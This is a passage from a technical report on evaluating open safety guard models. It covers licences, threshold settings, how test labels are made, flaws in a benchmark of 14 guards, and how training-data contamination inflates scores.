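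Finally, an evaluator who runs the weights locally is not bound by the terms of an API, a service that runs the model on someone else's computers. In Dawid_M's thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum, a user who accessed Gemma through Google's service learned that the service's terms applied, rather than those for downloaded weights. Such terms can be much stricter. Databricks's terms for the Google models it hosts bar customers from using outputs to develop a similar or competing product, so a developer who used one of those models to label training data for a rival could breach them. Apache 2.0, OpenMDW and the Gemma terms don't include this ban, or any clause against testing a model or publishing the results.

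NVIDIA's October 2025 licence is more awkward for security researchers because it ends a user's rights if they circumvent a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" without substituting a similar one. The clause seems to target people who strip protections from a product, but a researcher who looks for prompts that fool a guard might worry that it applies to them. NVIDIA can also update the licence to meet legal requirements, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement is irrevocable and has no guardrail clause.

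### From a score to a blocked message

OpenGuardrails is a platform that turns a guard model's output into a decision. A company can install it as a gateway, so that messages pass through it on their way to the main model, or call it as an API and act on the result itself. Each request can specify which categories to check and what threshold to use. The platform builds the guard's prompt from the active categories, and the guard scores "safe" and "unsafe" as candidates for its first token. The platform converts the two scores into a probability that the message is unsafe, as Shieldstral does with "yes" and "no", and flags the message if the probability reaches the threshold. A separate component finds and masks personal data.

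A bank and a fiction-writing site could run the same OpenGuardrails weights with different categories switched on. In Wang and Li's example, the bank concentrates on leaked data and fraudulent advice, while the fiction site turns off political filtering. A test of OpenGuardrails covers only one configuration, so the settings need to appear next to the score.

The setting names can be confusing. Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a low threshold, but they name their preset thresholds by size: low is 0.3, medium 0.5 and high 0.7. It is safer for evaluators to report the threshold's value, because a reader told only that sensitivity was "high" cannot tell which threshold was used.

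Wang and Li present this adjustable threshold as an advantage over Qwen3Guard, which writes its verdict as text and offers only a strict and a loose reading of "controversial". They correctly note that Qwen3Guard's first token carries no verdict, but they overstate the case when they conclude that continuous tuning is impossible. The verdict comes slightly later in the line, and anyone with the weights can read the scores for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" at that point and set a threshold on them. An evaluator would have to test whether those scores separate borderline cases well.

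any-guardrail, from Mozilla.ai, solves a different problem. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that most guards have their own way of preparing inputs and reading outputs, which makes them tedious to compare. The software handles this for each guard, so a researcher can change the guard's name in a short program and run the same texts again. Its catalogue, *Guardrails*, has 17 entries for content safety, including five hosted services, along with others for prompt injection, personal data and general-purpose judges.

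Every guard returns its result in the same form: whether the text is acceptable, which categories it triggered and, where possible, a risk score. The guards still differ in what they accept and return. DuoGuard takes a single text, with no separate fields for prompt and response. The score is empty for gpt-oss-safeguard because that model writes a verdict without a probability. For this model, the interface also appends an instruction to the user's policy so that the answer ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

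Sometimes the model ends with neither. According to the documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, any-guardrail then marks the text as unacceptable and records that it could not read the verdict. That is a sensible default in a product, where letting harm through may be worse than a false alarm, but it can mislead in an evaluation. If the output is unreadable for a random 3% of items and the researcher does not check the record, the guard will appear to catch 3% of the harmful items without having judged them, and to wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones. Researchers can easily avoid this by reporting unreadable outputs separately.

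NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from 2023, lets developers write rules, or "rails", for what happens before and after the main model answers. A guard model can serve as one of the checks. Results from such a system depend on the rules as well as the guard, so they are weak evidence about the guard alone.

ROOST contributes mostly by bringing people together. In its Model Community, teams whose job is writing policies can share what they learn about how models such as Shieldstral and PolicyLM apply those policies, which developers' own benchmarks rarely cover.

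### Filtering, labelling and scoring

AI developers use guards to filter training data for other models. In a safety notice for one of its models, NVIDIA states that it used a guard built on Gemma 3 to exclude potentially illegal or harmful content from training. The guard was trained on one of NVIDIA's public safety datasets, so any gaps in that dataset could carry over to a model that wasn't trained on it directly.

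A filter makes both kinds of mistake on a large scale. If our example guard, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, filters 10 million documents of which 1% are unsafe, it removes 80,000 unsafe documents and 495,000 safe ones, and leaves 20,000 unsafe ones behind. The unsafe share falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but about six of every seven deleted documents are harmless. If those are mostly medical advice or news about crime, the new model could learn less about those subjects.

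Developers can adjust the threshold to keep scarce examples. When Mistral prepared Shieldstral's image data, it had a second model score every image-question pair and discarded those that looked mislabelled. It filtered the plentiful non-violations strictly but was more lenient with violations because it had few of them. This kept rare examples, presumably along with some wrong labels.

Labelling is the second research use, and it often mixes human and machine judgments. For Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA collected about 86,000 samples and had people annotate prompts, images and responses. It filled gaps with synthetic data, such as harmless prompts that lead to unsafe responses, and had language models label some of it. To protect its annotators, NVIDIA told them to skip very graphic images, so there may be fewer human labels for some of the worst material the guard will have to classify.

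*GLiGuard* (2026) shows how labels pass from one guard to the next. Its developers trained their guard on WildGuard's data and kept the original labels for harm and refusal. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assign each unsafe item one of 14 harm categories and each unsafe prompt one of 11 jailbreak strategies. GPT-4.1 was given the existing safety label with the text and told to choose a category, so it would probably assign a specific harm to a harmless prompt that WildGuard's data wrongly marked as unsafe. The paper describes WildGuard's labels as human-annotated, but some came from OpenAI's moderation service, so GLiGuard was trained on some of another classifier's labels.

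Guards also score attacks and defences. A researcher sends a set of jailbreak prompts to a chatbot, has a guard judge the answers, and reports the share judged harmful as the attack success rate. SalamahBench, the Arabic safety test, uses guards such as Qwen3Guard to judge chatbots' answers in this way. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but the guard's mistakes affect the result. If the true rate is s, the guard's recall is R and its false positive rate is F, then

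measured rate = sR + (1 − s)F.

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 10%. With our example guard as the judge, the measured rate is 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. A new defence then cuts the true rate to 2%, and the measured rate falls to 1.6% + 4.9% = 6.5%. The defence stopped four fifths of the successful attacks, but the researcher would report that it stopped about half. With good estimates of R and F on these answers, the researcher could solve the equation for s, the true rate. How well a guard does as a judge has to be measured, and it may do worse on jailbroken answers than on its usual tests.

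Using the same guard as both defence and judge is a more serious mistake. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them harmful, and an output guard blocks eight of the ten. If the same guard then judges the remaining answers with the same settings, it will pass them all again. The measured success rate will be zero, although the true rate is 2%. A different guard might detect the two harmful answers if it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

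### Deployment in products

There is good evidence that companies use guards in their own development work. NVIDIA's filtering is one documented case, and Mistral's plan to screen fine-tuning data with Shieldstral is another, though Mistral describes only the purpose and not a result. OpenAI's own services use its internal Safety Reasoner, not the openly released gpt-oss-safeguard weights.

There is much less evidence about outside customers. The documentation for a CrowdStrike security product reproduces Meta's Llama licence, so the product probably contains a Llama model or a derivative. The notice does not show whether that model is a guard or how many customers' messages it processes. Wang and Li call OpenGuardrails production-ready and report that 95% of requests take under about 275 milliseconds, but their paper names no company that uses the platform.

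Download counts don't show how widely guard models are used. The DuoGuard page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed 157 downloads for the smallest version. An automated test that fetches the same files every night could account for many downloads, while a company can download a guard once, copy it to a thousand servers and check every message its users send. Meta also distributes its models through Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so one site's count misses some users.

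Evidence is lacking partly because people can run these models privately, which also makes the models attractive. Meta notes that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model returns, unless they share it. A company that runs an Apache-licensed guard on its own servers and never distributes it does not have to tell anyone. Meta's licence requires products that contain its models to display "Built with Llama", so Llama-based guards probably leave more public traces than Qwen3Guard or Shieldstral, even if companies use them less.

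We mostly lack results from live use. *Introducing any-guardrail* reports a common complaint that guards work poorly in a company's own setting, because the harm categories don't fit or the messages are unlike the training data, but it gives no names or error rates. NVIDIA did test its newest guard on ordinary material, using three general test sets that it assumed to be entirely safe. The guard flagged 0.1% of the questions about diagrams, 2.3% of those in a set of mixed academic problems and 5.8% of those about documents (about 300 false alarms in 5,188 questions). A company whose customers upload invoices and contracts would learn more from the 5.8% figure than from an average F1, but it would still have to run the guard on its own documents to find out how often the guard would block a paying customer.

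## How test items get their labels

Someone has to decide the right answers before anyone can score a guard model. NVIDIA, for example, could count about 300 false alarms among its questions about documents only because it had assumed every question was safe. These reference labels usually come from human annotators, another classifier, a large language model, or the way developers built the dataset, and each source introduces its own kind of error.

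### Human annotators

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a dataset of questions paired with answers. Crowdworkers checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, then marked it safe or unsafe. In the larger of two releases, each pair received about three annotations on average, and the workers agreed on the safety label 82% of the time. Many labels therefore depend partly on which workers annotated the pair.

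*Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) shows that one BeaverTails file has 33,396 rows but only 11,088 distinct pairs, and that 3,075 of those pairs (28%) appear with both labels. An evaluator who keeps the first label for each pair will have a different answer key from one who takes a majority vote.

People can agree much more closely than this. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience judged whether a written policy allowed a request. All three agreed on 186 of 200 cases, and discussing the other 14 changed only three of the majority labels. The annotators shared a guideline, but they also answered a narrower question than whether an answer is harmful, so we can't tell how much the guideline helped.

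### Another classifier's score

A classifier can label far more text than people can. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied when language models continue ordinary web text with something toxic. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, they took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each into a prompt and a continuation, and scored both halves with Google's Perspective API. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition can include a rude joke but excludes a polite request for help with a poisoning. When three of the researchers judged 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time.

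Crowdworkers' mistakes partly cancel out over many items, but a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar items, so a bigger test set doesn't average them out. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, recall that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic in early tests by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed it. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A guard that handles such cases correctly scores lower against Perspective's labels than one that has learned the same biases.

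The labels also depend on when someone ran the classifier. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, and the number above the toxicity cut-off fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Google had retrained Perspective in the meantime. Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rescore the prompts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts.

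### A large model's verdict

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes GuardZoo, a dataset that combines parts of nine others. Its developers found that translating the old labels into one taxonomy introduced errors, so they had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku label the items again. They accepted a label when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories, which settled 20,133 items. People labeled only the items on which the models disagreed, so nobody reviewed the items that all three models mislabeled in the same way.

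Such mistakes may be rare when the question is simple. Human reviewers checked all 1,000 machine-labelled records in *ATBench* (2026), a test set of AI agents' actions, and changed only five safe/unsafe verdicts, although they corrected 165 more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk. The reviewers belonged to the team that built the test and could see the existing labels, which may have made them more willing to accept a borderline verdict.

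Open guards can also label test items. Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 labelled the requests and responses in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of text and images. The three often disagreed about the same item, and the developers combined their verdicts instead of relying on one guard. An evaluator who later tested one of the three on these labels would be scoring it partly against its own verdicts.

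### Labels by construction

HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, needs no annotators because its developers wrote every item to be unsafe. The same is true of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, all of which a chatbot should refuse. The labels are mostly uncontroversial, but these sets can't reveal false alarms because they contain no safe requests. An evaluator also can't reuse the labels for a chatbot's responses, which may be refusals.

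Developers can construct safe items as well. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the dataset *POLY-GUARD*, which is unrelated to the guard called PolyGuard, from more than 1,000 rules that they extracted from over 150 policy documents. They used loosely restricted language models to write texts that broke a given rule, then generated safe counterparts on the same topic. As with Mistral's generated data, a label is wrong if the model didn't follow its instructions.

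### The comparison of 14 open guards

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, mixed several kinds of label in one test of 79,331 items.

| Source | Safe items | Unsafe items | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 | Perspective scores, cut at 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 | Crowdworkers |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 | Construction |
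| HarmBench | 0 | 103 | Construction |

They ran 14 guards on the prompts and ranked the guards by recall, because they considered missing harmful content worse than a false alarm. The next table shows recall for seven of the guards on three of the sources.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 80.1% | 94.8% | 100% |
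| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 73.8% | 72.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 100% |
| EthicalEye (0.27B) | 60.3% | 67.1% | 71.5% | 30.8% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 37.9% | 65.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 20.2% | 36.3% | 80.6% |

Harsh and colleagues conclude that a guard's size doesn't predict how well it detects harm, and that some widely used guards are dangerously conservative because they miss up to 75% of unsafe content. The labels can't support the second conclusion.

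Ranking by recall already favours strict guards. A guard that flagged every item would rank first, and its F1 of 0.71 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 guards. Judging by its recall and precision, Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the items labelled safe, compared with about 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. On balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward flagging everything, Qwen3Guard drops from first to seventh.

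The larger problem is that RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the items, including all of the safe ones and 73% of the unsafe ones. All of the study's false alarms and most of its misses are therefore disagreements with Perspective.

EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 7 of HarmBench's 103 harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 95. But EthicalEye did well on the Perspective-labelled text and finished eighth overall, four places above Llama Guard. That ranking would badly mislead a company that wanted to stop people asking for help with violence.

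Harsh and colleagues defend the ranking by pointing out that the leading guards rank similarly across sources. Qwen3Guard does come first on BeaverTails, and gpt-oss-safeguard does poorly there. But BeaverTails labels describe a question together with its answer, and the guards saw only the prompt. A guard that correctly passed a harmless question would therefore be marked wrong if the answer was harmful. Some guards may also have been trained on BeaverTails. BeaverTails provides better evidence than the Perspective scores of how well these guards classify prompts, but the evidence is still weak.

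### Labels for text the guards never saw

The RealToxicityPrompts labels have a similar flaw, which is visible only in the study's appendix. Perspective gives each half of a sentence a score for toxicity, threat, profanity and other attributes. For each attribute k, Harsh and colleagues averaged the prompt's score p_k and the continuation's score c_k, then took the highest average:

score = max over k of (p_k + c_k) / 2.

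They labelled the item unsafe if this score was above 0.5, but gave the guards only the prompt.

Suppose a sentence begins "The mayor walked up to the microphone and" and ends with a string of insults. If the halves score 0.10 and 0.94 for toxicity, the average is 0.52 and the item counts as unsafe. A guard that passes the harmless first half is marked as missing an unsafe item. If the insults come first and score 0.80, and the ending scores 0.10, the average is 0.45. The item then counts as safe unless another attribute scores higher, and a guard that flags the insults is marked as raising a false alarm.

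These cases are probably common, since Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity is usually confined to one half of the sentence. Only 21,744 prompts in the original dataset had a toxicity score above the cut-off, but the 14-guard comparison labels 31,583 items as unsafe. So at least 9,839 of those items, or 31%, have prompts that Perspective did not score above the cut-off for toxicity, though some may have scored high on another attribute.

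Threats may appear hard to detect partly because their labels are unstable. The guards had their lowest average recall, 43%, in the threats category, and Harsh and colleagues treat threats as the hardest harm to detect. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the data, scores for the "threat" attribute changed the most.

### Moving the threshold

Harsh and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the cut-off of 0.5 by relabelling the Perspective items at four others.

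| Cut-off | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all items labelled unsafe | 90.6% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3Guard's recall | 71.2% | 75.7% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3Guard's precision | 96.5% | 89.9% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3Guard's rank by F1 | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 7th | 10th |

They conclude that the ranking is stable. This is true at the top of the recall ranking, where Qwen3Guard, Nemotron and WildGuard lead throughout, but PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, falls from fourth at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. The F1 ranking is not stable, and Qwen3Guard goes from first to tenth even though its verdicts don't change. They also defend 0.5 as the point where F1 peaks, but in their own results each of the five guards with the best recall has a higher F1 at 0.4.

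The labels change so much because 37,513 of the RealToxicityPrompts items, more than half, have scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging the scores of an item's toxic half and its harmless half would produce many scores in this range.

Nor is 0.5 a natural boundary. Gehman and colleagues read Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, so they don't carry over to other collections. To adjust a score s for a collection where a share π is toxic, we multiply the odds:

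adjusted odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π).

If 5% of a collection is toxic, a score of 0.5 gives odds of 1 × 0.05 / 0.95, which is a 5% chance of toxicity.

The threshold test can't show whether Perspective's scores are right. If Perspective scores a harmless sentence higher than a vicious one, any cut-off between the two scores mislabels both sentences.

### The policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard

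The 24.9% recall of gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the policy that Harsh and colleagues gave it. In the appendix, they say only that they used "NIST category-specific policy prompts" and had the guard return a label with a rationale. NIST is the US standards agency, but the researchers defined the eight harm categories themselves. They don't print the policies or say whether the guard checked each item against all eight categories or only one.

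A sensible policy on threats would probably prohibit threatening a person but allow a news report that quotes a threat. Perspective might still score the quoted words as threatening, and a guard that correctly allowed the report would then be marked wrong.

The same guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, did far better in *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system of language models that debate each case. It had a recall of 73.6% on 1,785 items from eight datasets and flagged about 5% of the safe items. The items and labels were different, so we can't attribute the gap to the policy alone, but the 24.9% doesn't depend only on the model's weights.

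### Turning every verdict into safe or unsafe

Label normalisation, the step that translates the guards' outputs into common labels, involves choices that can affect the results. Harsh and colleagues counted PoliteGuard's "impolite" label as unsafe and its other three as safe, so a polite request for a bomb recipe would probably count as safe. They also excluded outputs they couldn't read, so a few items may have been scored for some guards but not others.

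The choice that mattered most was how to count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict.

| Measure | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.75% | 83.97% |
| Precision | 89.12% | 68.79% |
| F1 | 61.33% | 75.63% |
| Rank by recall | 10th | 1st |

Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" verdicts as unsafe to catch more harm, but they also report results with those verdicts counted as safe. Based on their figures, Qwen3Guard classified about 30,200 items as controversial. About 53% of these had an unsafe label, compared with 89% of the items it classified as unsafe and 26% of those it classified as safe. The controversial verdict was therefore informative, but counting it as either safe or unsafe gets about half of these items wrong. Balanced accuracy is almost the same under both rules, at 0.70 and 0.69, but the study's top model ranks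 first because of the rule the study chose.

Qwen's evaluation has a subtler version of this problem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt datasets, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard. According to the note under the table, Qwen used whichever reading of "controversial" scored better on each dataset, which a customer with unlabelled messages can't do. With one reading throughout, the guard's average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard's.

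### When a wrong verdict is a policy disagreement

The better way to label a prompt depends on the dataset's policy. A team that trusts the chatbot to answer responsibly would label "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" safe, while a team that wants to stop risky requests early might label it unsafe. A guard that flags the question would then be wrong only on the first team's test set.

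The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures this effect on two real datasets, Aegis from NVIDIA and OpenAI's moderation set.

| Guard | F1 on Aegis | F1 on OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" as unsafe | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" as safe | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 |

WildGuard scores 18 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis but seven points lower on OpenAI's set. The datasets contain different items, which could explain some of that reversal. But within each dataset, the two Qwen3Guard rows use the same weights and the same items, and a stricter reading raises the score on Aegis and lowers it on OpenAI's set. The simplest explanation is that Aegis has a stricter policy.

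Two classifiers can also give opposite verdicts without either being wrong. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists texts on which Llama Guard and Perspective differ most. One, a garbled advertisement for cannabis seeds, scored 0.93 with Llama Guard and 0.08 with Perspective. The advertisement isn't rude, so the low score fits Perspective's definition of toxicity. Llama Guard's taxonomy covers controlled substances, so its high score is reasonable too. If Perspective supplied the reference label, Llama Guard's verdict would count as a false alarm.

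A single policy may call for different labels in different settings. Kang and colleagues note that a privacy violation means something different on social media than in human resources. An employee's home address belongs in a payroll request, for example, but posting it publicly could endanger them.

Relabelling a dataset under one policy can remove some of these disagreements, but it can also favour whoever does the relabelling. The *CourtGuard* team reviewed items where its system disagreed with the existing label, and changed the label when three people all agreed with the system. This changed 14.67% of the BeaverTails labels and 14.44% of the ToxicChat labels. The paper describes this as removing "label noise", but acknowledges that many of the changes reflect a different policy or a different thing being labelled. In some ToxicChat items, for instance, the chatbot's response was missing.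 The original label could still describe a toxic prompt, while the new one was "safe" because an empty response can't help anyone do harm.

Reviewers changed labels only to match CourtGuard's verdict, so the changes could only raise its score. They didn't look for items where CourtGuard and the original label were both wrong, which would have required reviewing a random sample of the items on which the two agreed.

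## How testing on familiar data inflates scores

Even when every reference label is right, a guard can score higher on a test set than it would on new messages because it was trained on the same or very similar data. This risk is common with open guards because developers often use the same public datasets for training and testing. Before comparing two guards, an evaluator has to find out how similar each guard's training data is to the test set.

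### Three ways for a test to be familiar

The clearest case is contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies of them. The guard can then memorise the answers, so its score on those items is very weak evidence of how well it classifies new ones.

A test can also share a source with the training data without sharing any items, because developers often split one dataset into a training part and a test part. Suppose a team collects all its unsafe prompts from a forum where people write in lower case, and all its safe prompts from a customer help desk where people use normal capitalization. A guard could do well on the test part by learning to flag lower-case text, but it would miss unsafe prompts written with capital letters.

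Finally, a guard may have learned the test's labelling conventions or prompt style from other data. If its training labels mark all swearing as unsafe, it will do well on any test set that follows the same rule, even one that other people collected years later.

Each kind of contamination needs its own check. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it, and concludes that a private test set prevents only the leaking of the items themselves. If a company writes 500 secret prompts that imitate a well-known jailbreak collection, no guard can have memorised them, but a guard trained on that collection has already learned from the same patterns.

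If a product's users send prompts similar to a guard model's training data, that training will help the model in the product as well as on the test. The score misleads people when they take it as an estimate of the model's performance on messages unlike the training data.

### Searching the training data

Exact matching is the easiest check to run. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a small Polish guard they trained on 26,248 texts. They lowercased all the texts, collapsed runs of spaces, and searched their training and validation data for items from six public test sets.

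| Test set | Items | Found in the guard's data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | 149 dropped, 851 kept |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | 461 dropped, 23,539 kept |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept |
| PolyGuardPrompts, Polish part | 1,725 | 0 | Kept |

PL-Guard had looked like the ideal test because people had annotated it by hand and it included 200 safe texts. The same qualities had made it attractive as training data, and the team had trained the guard on the entire test set. No one noticed the overlap until the audit.

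On PL-Guard, Baszta detected unsafe text with an F1 of 0.997 and flagged only 1.0% of safe texts. On PolyGuardPrompts, where Górski and colleagues found no matches with the training data, its F1 was 0.562 and it flagged 35.7% of harmless prompts. The two sets differ in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. A customer who saw only the PL-Guard scores would expect a nearly perfect guard. The team reports those scores as a warning and doesn't count them as results.

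Dropping the 149 matches from KLEJ CBD, a set of posts labelled for cyberbullying, was a weaker remedy. KLEJ CBD comes from a larger Polish collection called PolEval, and Baszta's training data includes cyberbullying posts from PolEval, so the remaining 851 items still share a source with the training data. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates could have passed their check. Their description of Baszta's F1 of 0.671 on these items as "zero-shot", meaning that the guard had not trained for the task, is therefore generous. KLEJ CBD was also the only one of the four usable test sets on which Baszta came first in their comparison with three other guards.

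Exact matching also misses trivial edits. "How do I unlock a stolen phone?" and "how do i unlock a stolen phone" differ only in capitalisation and a question mark, but this procedure would treat them as unrelated. A looser check looks for shared runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, reports many shared short runs, mostly common phrases, but none of ten words or more. It presents this as a sign that its results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. That conclusion is too strong, because a paraphrase need not share ten words in a row with the original, and a nine-word prompt can't match at all. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on a test after training on reworded test items, which n-gram filters miss.

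Researchers can find paraphrases with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. *StepGuard* (2026), another paper on guarding AI agents, uses this method to compare every test item with its nearest neighbour in the training data. When only the users' instructions were compared, at least 99.7% of test items had a similarity below 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. Similarity was higher when the comparison included descriptions of the agents' tools. High similarity doesn't show that the guard benefited from the overlap, so *StepGuard* also retrained the guard without the training records whose tools closely resembled the test's tools, and found no systematic fall in its scores. The retraining is better evidence than the similarity figures because it measures how the overlap affected the scores.

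All these searches require the training data. Górski and colleagues could search their own training data but not the rival guards', so a test set that was clean for Baszta may have been contaminated for Qwen3Guard. An outsider comparing guards whose training data is closed will often have to record the overlap as unknown.

### Leaving out a whole source

In a held-out-source check, the researcher doesn't look for copies but trains the classifier on all but one of the datasets and tests it on the one left out.

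Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared classifiers' scores on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text with about 105,000 items. The classifiers were simple ones that read the internal activations of a general language model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin measured them by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The classifier built on Llama had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test items came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test items came from a dataset it had never trained on. Across four language models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

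Six of the datasets had official test parts, which allows a comparison of accuracy with and without the source in training.

| Dataset | Source in training | Source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

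The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little (deepset's test set has only 116 items), but the large ones are hard to dismiss. The Enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails, all labelled harmless. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when it was trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when the training data included none. A company that relied on the lower figure when choosing a classifier for its email assistant could have had far more harmless emails flagged than it expected.

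One likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified an item's source dataset 89% of the time using the same activations, and 97% of the time using a more interpretable version of them. In the main comparison, six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to determine the label. This would explain only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless items.

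Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Leaving out a source can also prevent a classifier from learning something it legitimately needs. For example, two of the sources contain plain harmful requests. The classifier caught 71.1% of these requests when the two sources were left out one at a time, and 44.6% when both were left out together. Some of that drop comes from missing knowledge rather than from losing shortcuts.

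A held-out dataset may still overlap with the training data. About a tenth of the items in Fomin's collection, all of them harmless texts, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its copies from the others, so the scores on harmless text are probably still slightly inflated.

### Styles and labels learned elsewhere

Baszta also shows how training can fit a guard to a test without using the test's items. Its developers wanted it to do well on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts mostly worded as commands to a chatbot. Most of their training texts were statements, so they generated several hundred synthetic prompts worded as commands. None of the Gadzi Język items turned up in the training data.

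Górski and colleagues report that adding 340 such prompts about crime raised the guard's F1 on that category from 0.675 to 0.985. This is much less impressive than it sounds. Of the 520 test items, 505 have the crime label, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of

2 × 505 / (2 × 505 + 15) = 0.985.

An earlier version of Baszta, without those prompts, also scored 0.985. A better test was to remove all the synthetic data from a later version, which lowered its average F1 across the five categories from 0.633 to 0.472. This suggests that matching the style helped, although one category had only four positive items and the team had set the thresholds on the test items.

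Tuning a guard's thresholds on test data can also inflate its score, even when its training data is clean. Baszta at first seemed to beat Sójka, an existing Polish guard, by an average F1 of 0.699 to 0.619. But Baszta's developers had tuned its thresholds on part of Gadzi Język and left Sójka's at the default. When they tuned both guards on the same part and tested them on the rest, Sójka led by 0.782 to 0.712, but the difference was too uncertain to show which guard was better.

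A guard can also score higher because it was trained on the label categories used in the test. PolyGuardPrompts has labels converted to Llama Guard's categories, which HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish guard, was trained to output. HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.816 on the Polish prompts, against 0.562 for Baszta. Górski and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the match in labels, though HerBERT-PL-Guard may simply be the better guard. It also flagged far fewer harmless prompts than Baszta.

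A classifier can even score lower on familiar text if the labels are unfamiliar. Baszta's training data included some vulgar posts from BAN-PL, a collection from a Polish social network. The BAN-PL test labels record whether moderators removed a post, and moderators often left swearing alone. Baszta had learned to treat profanity as a violation in itself, so it flagged 85.5% of the posts that moderators had left up, while Sójka flagged 23.0%.

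### Estimating inflation across many guards

Fomin could retrain a simple classifier in minutes, but an outsider can't retrain Qwen3Guard without one of its sources. The alternative is to compare many finished guards on many test sets, some of which share a source with some guards' training data. A simple statistical model for this is

score = model effect + dataset effect + d × (trained on this source) + error.

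The model effect measures how good the guard is in general, and the dataset effect measures how easy the test set is. The term in brackets is 1 if the guard trained on the test set's source and 0 if it didn't, so d is the average number of points that this familiarity adds to a guard's score.

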